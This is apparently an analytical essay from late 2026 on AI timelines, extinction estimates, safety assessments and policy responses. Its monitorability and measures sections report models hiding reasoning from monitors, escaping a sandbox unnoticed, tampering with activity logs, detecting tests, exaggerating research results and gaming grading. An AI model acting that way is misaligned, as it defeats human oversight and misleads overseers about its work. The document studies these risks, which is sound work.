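Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, and the group publishes its mistakes. But a date that can move this much because of one report can also move back. The forecast should mainly lead people to prepare for the possibility of early arrival, even if they think 2035 or 2050 is more likely.

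### A test of AI doing AI research

The early forecasts depend on AI eventually coming up with research ideas as well as helping with research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

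This is consistent with METR's estimate. AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs while people choose what to try. A laboratory could double its speed this way and still depend on its researchers for new methods. That would fit Narayanan's expectation that AI will improve fastest at work a computer can check. The current speed-up might then stop well short of an intelligence explosion.

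However, the test covered only one problem, and two newer models did better on it without fully solving it. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores can't show whether they could have invented it. Researchers will keep facing this difficulty, because each new model is trained on text about the discoveries that would have made good tests. A better test would use methods that nobody has published yet.

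If a company lets AI do research faster than people can check it, exaggerated write-ups by the AI could also mislead the company about how well a new safety measure works.

Forecasters may disagree even when they have good test results. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters because people disagreed so much about what such results would mean. Some thought automated AI research would transform the economy, and others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

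### Personal estimates of extinction and takeover

Some prominent researchers have estimated the risk of disaster from AI, which is a separate question from when powerful AI will arrive. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Evan Hubinger, as mentioned earlier, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, although he considers current models low-risk.

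The two estimates are difficult to compare. Christiano gave no number, and "high" could mean 10% for a danger this serious or 60% in ordinary speech. A takeover could also leave people alive, so someone could consistently give it a much higher probability than extinction. Both researchers know the technology well, but that doesn't tell us how accurately they predict unprecedented events. People who consider AI very dangerous are also more likely to spend their careers on its safety.

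The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* examines why such estimates differ. The project brought together worried experts, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

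The gap therefore depends mostly on something the next few years won't settle, such as how a person judges arguments about machines that don't exist yet. Incident counts and test results are unlikely to end the dispute, and even a large conventional disaster might not bring the two groups much closer.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if its capabilities advance rapidly, but about 30% if they advance slowly. The experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. If governments did so on a large scale, the AI Futures Project's assumption of no deliberate slowdown would be wrong.

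### What forecasters expected in 2022

Old forecasts are a direct test of whether AI has advanced sooner than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and forecast dozens of nearer-term events.

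The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about well-known tests of AI, and the table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
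| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. General caution about new technology doesn't explain this, because both groups also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. But the four AI results aren't fully independent, because a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could account for all of them.

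The institute found that people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so the experts' better results on AI don't show that they are right to worry more about extinction. But those questions covered climate and weapons as well as AI, so poor results on one subject could offset good results on another. Scoring the AI questions alone would be a fairer test, although four closely related results couldn't show much.

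### What forecasters expected in 2024 and 2025

Even after ChatGPT's release, most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million reward, was about 2054. In 2025, the median expert polled by Murphy and colleagues gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Todd, who had argued that AGI could arrive by 2030, had given AI only a 7% chance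 of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted that AI would solve one, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Results outside mathematics were more mixed.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
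| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion by June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $500 billion in October 2025 |

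The two forecasts that proved too fast both came from *AI 2027*, which was unusually aggressive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Greenblatt (2025) had also seen reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, but found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it was only somewhat faster than before. The length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, but the very large jumps that had seemed possible did not occur.

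AI moved faster than most researchers and superforecasters expected, but slower than the small group that expected the fastest progress. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that whatever they said would happen within six months took six to eighteen months. Todd was an early believer in fast progress, so he has some interest in how these forecasts are judged, but he also scored his own forecasts and found that both of his clear misses had been too slow.

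### Forecasts of harm

Improvement in AI's mathematical ability does not itself harm anyone, so unexpected progress there doesn't show that harms were also unexpected. The Forecasting Research Institute scored questions on weapons, climate technology and AI progress, but not on chatbot failures or AI-enabled fraud, so there is no good forecast from 2022 to compare with the rise in recorded incidents. People who say these failures came early are mostly relying on their memory of what they expected.

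Large effects on overall employment and economic output had not arrived by October 2026, and Todd notes that most forecasters hadn't expected them by then. Some company heads had expected them sooner. Models' hacking abilities were months ahead of the trend, while AI-assisted attacks rose at about the time officials had warned they would. Those warnings dated only from June 2026, though, so they don't show what people expected in 2022 or 2024.

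The evidence for "sooner than expected" is thus much stronger for AI's capabilities than for its harms. Faster progress in capabilities also brings extreme risks closer, so anyone who cites that progress as a reason to concentrate on scams and lost jobs needs another reason to think that the time left to prevent a catastrophe hasn't shortened too.

The next large set of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The five-year period in the MIT and Queensland study ends in September 2030. If none of its 24 risks has caused a catastrophe by then, that alone will be weak evidence about any one of them, since the panel gave even dangerous capabilities a nearly four in five chance of not causing one. It would be stronger evidence that the panel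 was too worried overall if the risks were largely independent. Even then, researchers would have to decide which of the two scenarios the world had followed, because the absence of catastrophes could also mean that the mitigations had worked.

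## Safety assessments and whether extreme risks can be avoided

Forecasts can suggest when a dangerous AI system might exist, but not whether people could stop it from doing harm. Anyone who calls extreme risks avoidable is claiming that four conditions hold:

1. There is enough time to act.
2. Danger would show before it is too late.
3. Measures that work exist, or people can develop them in time.
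4. The people in charge would use them.

These conditions affect one another. Companies willing to slow down can create more time to build safeguards, and a safeguard that takes five years to build will come too late if the first clear warning comes two years before the disaster. Much of the evidence comes from safety assessments, in which a company or an outside group judges how dangerous particular models are. Assessors can test only existing models, while the worry is mostly about later ones.

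### Whether there is enough time

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, so they can't show whether the first condition is met. That condition also depends on how long people need to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

Even a modest response to a safety incident takes weeks. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while several teams tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. It was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October. An international agreement with inspections would take far longer than these changes to one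 organisation's own procedures.

Outside checks are slow too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In 2025, the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every 19 weeks. At that rate, it could grow by most of another doubling before the public hears that a threshold has been crossed.

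In May 2026, the AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. The institute then tracked the properties that oversight depends on. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. This surprise concerned oversight, whereas most of those in earlier forecasts concerned AI's capabilities.

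Governments and companies could allow more time by slowing AI development, so the first condition depends heavily on the fourth. Without a slowdown, there is probably enough time if AI that can match professionals arrives around 2050, but probably not if AI takes over AI research in 2027.

### Whether danger would show in time

Boaz Barak is fairly optimistic about warning signs. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that current models show *bounded misalignment*, meaning that their failures are connected with the task. A model may follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose, or push so hard to complete the task that it breaks rules any user would take for granted. It generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated aim. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests fit this description, since the company found no goal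 in them beyond the assigned exercise.

If Barak is right, people can use AI to monitor AI. Two models with different instructions would not secretly cooperate against their users, so the monitor can be at least as capable as the model it monitors. Adding monitors would also help. If three monitors each miss 30% of bad actions and their errors are independent, fewer than 3% of bad actions get past all three. If the monitors share a hidden aim, however, the second and third catch nothing that the first misses.

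One objection is that models may already be scheming and hiding it well. Barak accepts that tests for scheming are difficult and will get harder, but he notes that models can already carry out long plans. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. He argues that if planning ability led directly to scheming, some sign of it should have appeared by now. He also wants developers to monitor models throughout training, because a model that begins to scheme will probably be bad at it at first. He acknowledges that scheming could still emerge, and he neither defines bounded misalignment precisely nor proves that misalignment is usually bounded.

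The UK AI Security Institute's findings from December weaken the part of this argument that depends on people noticing. A model's *monitorability*, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, is how well people can tell what the model is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitors often read the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says plainly that alignment is not solved, and that oversight matters more as a result. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) gives the main figures:

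- GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes.
- When testers told recent models to leave something out of their written reasoning, they managed it better than earlier models did, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
- Testers told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 went along with this, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

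Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of the runs in that last test, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The testers had also switched off its safeguards and asked for the behaviour. The results therefore show what models can do, but are weak evidence of what they would do unasked. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

These findings show that people would be less likely to notice if models had hidden aims, at least for some kinds of misbehaviour, but not that models have them. AISI still considers monitoring useful where an action is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, and the monitor in the escape test caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions. This is somewhat reassuring, because a takeover would presumably need long plans and many steps. A small act of sabotage in a company's safety research might not, so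 monitoring could miss it.

Developers' own findings are similar. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was considerably harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. This is close to the adversarial behaviour Barak thinks current models lack, although an agent might do it only because a monitor was blocking its task. The agents' reasoning stayed readable, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with it, so people did get a warning in this case.

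Another weakness of tests is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96% of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim, and that a model without one always passes the test. If half the models with such an aim would fail, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. But if 95% of the models with such an aim would recognise the test and behave well, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass, which lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

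A model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behavior, so the 96% figure doesn't make the results worthless. But AISI found that models sometimes act differently when they are monitored, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told about a monitor. A model that constantly suspects a test could also become careless with real systems. Anthropic's models did some of their damage because they mistook a real company for part of an exercise.

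### Whether there are measures that work

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to show that existing models are safe enough. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company used only internally. The report first argues that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, Anthropic's failure to find severe hidden misalignment is good evidence that there isn't much. The report adds that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining harm.

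Much of the rest depends on the first claim, because a clean record would prove very little if a model could hide what it was doing. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get bigger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also notes an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic did not notice at the time. A safeguard can therefore exist and work in principle without protecting anybody.

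Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which appeared in October. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. The review was fairly light, and they saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

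A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are, so limited capability is a perfectly good reason for calling a risk low. As models improve, however, it becomes a worse one, for several reasons:

- Each new model comes closer to the level at which it could do serious damage, and nobody knows exactly where that level is.
- Testers need tasks that the model fails in order to show that it lacks an ability. When METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did so well that the results could not set an upper limit on what it could do. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on other evidence.
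- A more capable model may also be better at hiding what it does, which undermines the claim about covert capabilities at the same time.

Safeguards and alignment training would have to make up for the lost protection. According to METR, they weren't yet good enough to do so in August.

Anthropic's newer models look better on one relevant test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low in November. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This large improvement within about five months suggests that developers can train out some dangerous behaviours quickly. However, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than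 other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Part of the fall from 39% could reflect better recognition of tests, and the low risk rating is Anthropic's own assessment.

Barak's hopes for the longer run rest on a similar trend. If AI helps to build and align its successors, he argues, misalignment will either grow or shrink from one generation to the next, because it is very unlikely to stay exactly the same. A simple version of this is:

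misalignment after *n* generations = misalignment now × *r*^*n*

Over ten generations, misalignment falls to about a third of its present level if *r* is 0.9, and rises to more than two and a half times its present level if *r* is 1.1. Barak thinks developers can keep *r* below 1 through investment and careful work, without a new discovery, but says this remains to be seen. Nobody has measured *r*, and a single number can't capture all the ways a model might go wrong. A company could also believe that *r* was below 1 merely because its models had become better at passing tests.

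Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the disagreement about measures in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic could achieve safety by improving its operations if safety mainly takes competence and a sincere concern for the future, but that the outlook is grim for every company if the problems go well beyond that. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is evidence that better operations can reduce known faults, but it can't show whether they will be enough for a system that understands its tests better than its makers do.

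Outsiders may soon be able to judge this better. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, with no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential facts. It did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which quotes its reason that the information could speed up other developers. The facts that would let the public check a safety claim may therefore be the same ones that would help a competitor move faster.

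### Whether the people in charge would act

Companies have already stopped work for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) had reported a two-week pause of some training in August. These pauses cost money and delayed products, so they are better evidence than a promise that companies are willing to pause. But they were short, and a company that pauses to fix its own fault can expect to restart soon. Pausing for a year while rivals carried on would be much harder.

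Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives the main reason to doubt that any company would pass a safety assessment. He thinks competition pushes all the leading developers to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Many of their employees seem to want outside help. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

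By December the measures were at very different stages:

| Measure | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of the most capable models' training and evaluation | OpenAI | happened; ended on 1 October |
| Pause of the riskiest cyber tests | AISI | happened; most testing has resumed |
| No live internet access in frontier training, and a safety review before wider use | OpenAI | company rules, in force |
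| International tools to pace automated AI development | employees who signed the letter | request |
| Law with outside testing, power to block training and a waiting period | Dario Amodei | proposal |
| Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | proposal |

A company can change its own safety rules. Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic has made other sacrifices, such as delaying Mythos, and that it can raise standards across the industry only if it is one of the leading companies. The case for flexibility is reasonable if no rival would stop, but the change makes the fourth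 condition depend less on what Anthropic promised and more on what everyone agrees to do.

Amodei's proposals are an attempt at such an agreement. He called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

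The waiting period would delay extreme capability by more than it may seem to. In the earlier made-up example, extreme capability was six doublings away and, at four months per doubling, arrived at month 24. Waiting 60 to 90 days at each doubling would delay it to between month 36 and month 42, assuming that every developer in the world obeys and nobody makes up the lost time between waits.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports. He meant that the leading companies would be writing rules that protect them from competitors. Barak sees a similar danger in a pause, which could preserve the advantage of today's AI leaders just as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved that of countries that had already tested a bomb. Outside evaluators and risk assessments would burden a small company more than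 Anthropic, but the waiting period would mostly slow whoever has the strongest model. Other critics wanted stricter regulation and thought that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic made it too hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested setting the limits using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

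Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. This can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity wouldn't prevent those gains. Paul Christiano fears that this kind of training is teaching models to game their grading. The two companies seem to agree that some limit would be useful, which is new, but they haven't agreed on how to measure it.

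Any pause or limit would also need verification. Barak notes that "pausing AI" can mean anything from training no bigger models to switching off the existing ones. If companies stop training new models but keep selling old ones, they may compete even harder for customers. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models stronger, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use. Barak nevertheless wants research on verification and thinks a verified pause should be an option. Governments haven't settled who would enforce it. Britain's AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, but that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

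### Whether AI would seek power at all

All four conditions take for granted that there is a danger to avoid. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the usual arguments for one succeed. He concentrates on a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
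3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth steps rely on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in which Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help with many goals, the second is that many systems would therefore pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim, which the first doesn't establish. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

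Slight misalignment isn't enough for a catastrophe either. An AI system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being a threat. To cause a catastrophe, a system must give so little weight to human control that it would sacrifice that control for something else. Carlsmith's supporters point to training that went wrong, such as a program that was supposed to open chests and learned to collect keys instead. Thorstad answers that the systems in these examples were very simple. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, the model refused and gave the right moral reasons. He also examines mathematical theorems in which "most" possible goals favour keeping one's options open, and argues that they don't show that AI systems would sacrifice human control.

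GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew what people would consider wrong, but this is weaker evidence of how a model acts in the middle of a long task. In Anthropic's experiments on the break-ins, when Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, its behavior changed little. It wasn't seeking power over humanity, so the experiments don't support Carlsmith's argument, but they do show that moral understanding doesn't reliably prevent harmful behavior. The danger might also require only one power-seeking system, rather than a wide range of them, if that system were capable enough and nobody could stop it. Barak warns that even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm if people put such systems in charge of important decisions, including the development of other AI.

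Suppose Thorstad is right anyway. The risk of a takeover is:

risk = chance that an AI system seeks catastrophic power × chance that people fail to stop it

Thorstad's argument is about the first factor, the chance of an attempt. If it lowers that chance from 20% to 2%, and people would fail to stop half of such attempts, the risk falls from 10% to 1%. An extreme outcome would be less likely but no easier to avoid, because people would still fail half the time. The two factors are partly linked, since prevention is also easier if safe systems are easier to build than Carlsmith thinks. But Thorstad argues only that the difficulty is unproven, and developers would still need a method for building safe systems that they had good reason to trust.

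## What the timing means for priorities

Conventional harms have already begun, while no AI system has yet caused an extreme one. Many people conclude that governments and donors should deal with the present harms first. Some add that the debate about extinction makes this harder, because it takes attention and money away from those harms.

### The distraction claim

Ethan Mollick's version is the mildest. In his November interview with Mills, he agreed that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he fears that a panicked public won't be able to discuss anything else. He wants a jobs policy that encourages employers to use AI to help their staff rather than replace them.

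Marcus thinks ten years of warnings have mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because each new claim that AI will kill everyone brings in billions more from investors. He adds that none of the safety research funded by worried donors has produced a working solution. He still expects AI to cause deaths and doesn't trust companies to regulate themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also blames the industry for the extinction story.

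AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, is more concerned with who gets funding and influence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp note that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme also placed someone in the office of one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp think superintelligence is a convenient worry for companies because it never threatens this year's profits. They reason that profits will continue if people keep control of AI, and will no longer matter if everyone dies.

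Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that researchers and officials should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, because their resources are limited and generally intelligent AI "seems remote". In July 2025 Brookings could point to signs that progress had slowed, and it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary technician. That description is no longer fair, since METR now attributes most of a large speed-up in Anthropic's progress to help from AI. The argument can't rest on a general slowdown, though it could still rest on the experts who expect AGI around 2050.

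These critics worry about different scarce resources. Mollick is concerned about public conversation, Marcus and AlgorithmWatch about money and power, and Brookings about experts' working time. Evidence that one of these resources is safe doesn't show that the others are.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern with three online experiments. These ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but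 not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, the first group should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
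|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects are positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, only the +0.18 was clearly more than chance. Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not recur in June, although half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American. The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction, by about a quarter of a point out of five. People in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely.

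*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so if she had a bias, it probably ran against this finding. The design is limited, though, because participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas Mollick is worried about months of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, because rating one higher didn't require rating another lower. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public discourse shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice about concern, but a committee that spends an hour on one risk can't spend that hour on another.

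Public opinion may also have changed since 2024. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jacob Coxon's warnings were in the news that month, so some of this concern may fade. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. That 64% could include both people worried about jobs and people worried about extinction.

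Campaigners have found that the two worries can reinforce each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in governing AI, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about conventional harms, and the distraction claim is partly wrong about the politics. But a voter who joins a campaign out of concern about chatbots' effects on teenagers may not support limits on training AI models.

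### Legislative time and money

There is some evidence that institutions continued to address present harms after the extinction statement of May 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as larger dangers. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants that year to groups working on present harms, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose.

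The Bletchley summit is a partial exception. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with extreme risk, and the British government said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

Judging by this record, the extinction debate doesn't seem to have severely distracted people from present harms, but a mild distraction is still possible. Interest in all AI topics was growing after ChatGPT appeared, so present harms might have received even more attention without that debate. Comparing the $336 million with the $200 million wouldn't settle the question either, since the sums cover different periods. To show distraction, we would need to know what donors would otherwise have funded. Someone who stopped funding alignment research might give the money to malaria prevention instead of work on biased hiring software.

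The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a clearer case of narrowing. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new one leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, though it still covers fraud, unreliable systems and jobs. The narrower scope is meant to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. This is a sensible division of labour if the panel covers the missing subjects well. Otherwise, governments will have lost an authoritative summary of the evidence on several conventional harms.

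The warnings of September 2026 led to more discussion than legislation in Congress. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported that President Trump was largely brushing off the concerns, and Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) drew attention to congressional inaction. Concern about extinction is unlikely to have displaced much other legislation if Congress wasn't passing laws about extinction either. Counting hearings by subject before and after that September would be a better test, because attention could have shifted without any change in the law.

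### Why "sooner" does not settle "first"

Suppose there were no distraction at all. A government would still have to decide where to spend its next million, and an example with invented numbers shows why the date of a harm can't decide that. Two programmes cost the same:

- Programme A addresses a conventional harm that is certain to kill 1,000 people a year. It prevents 10% of those deaths and so saves 100 lives a year.
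- Programme B addresses an event that would kill a million people and may or may not happen within five years. It lowers the chance of that event by one hundredth, for example from 5% to 4.95%.

The number of lives that Programme B saves *in expectation*, meaning on average over many similar situations, is:

lives saved per year = chance of the event × 0.01 × 1,000,000 ÷ 5

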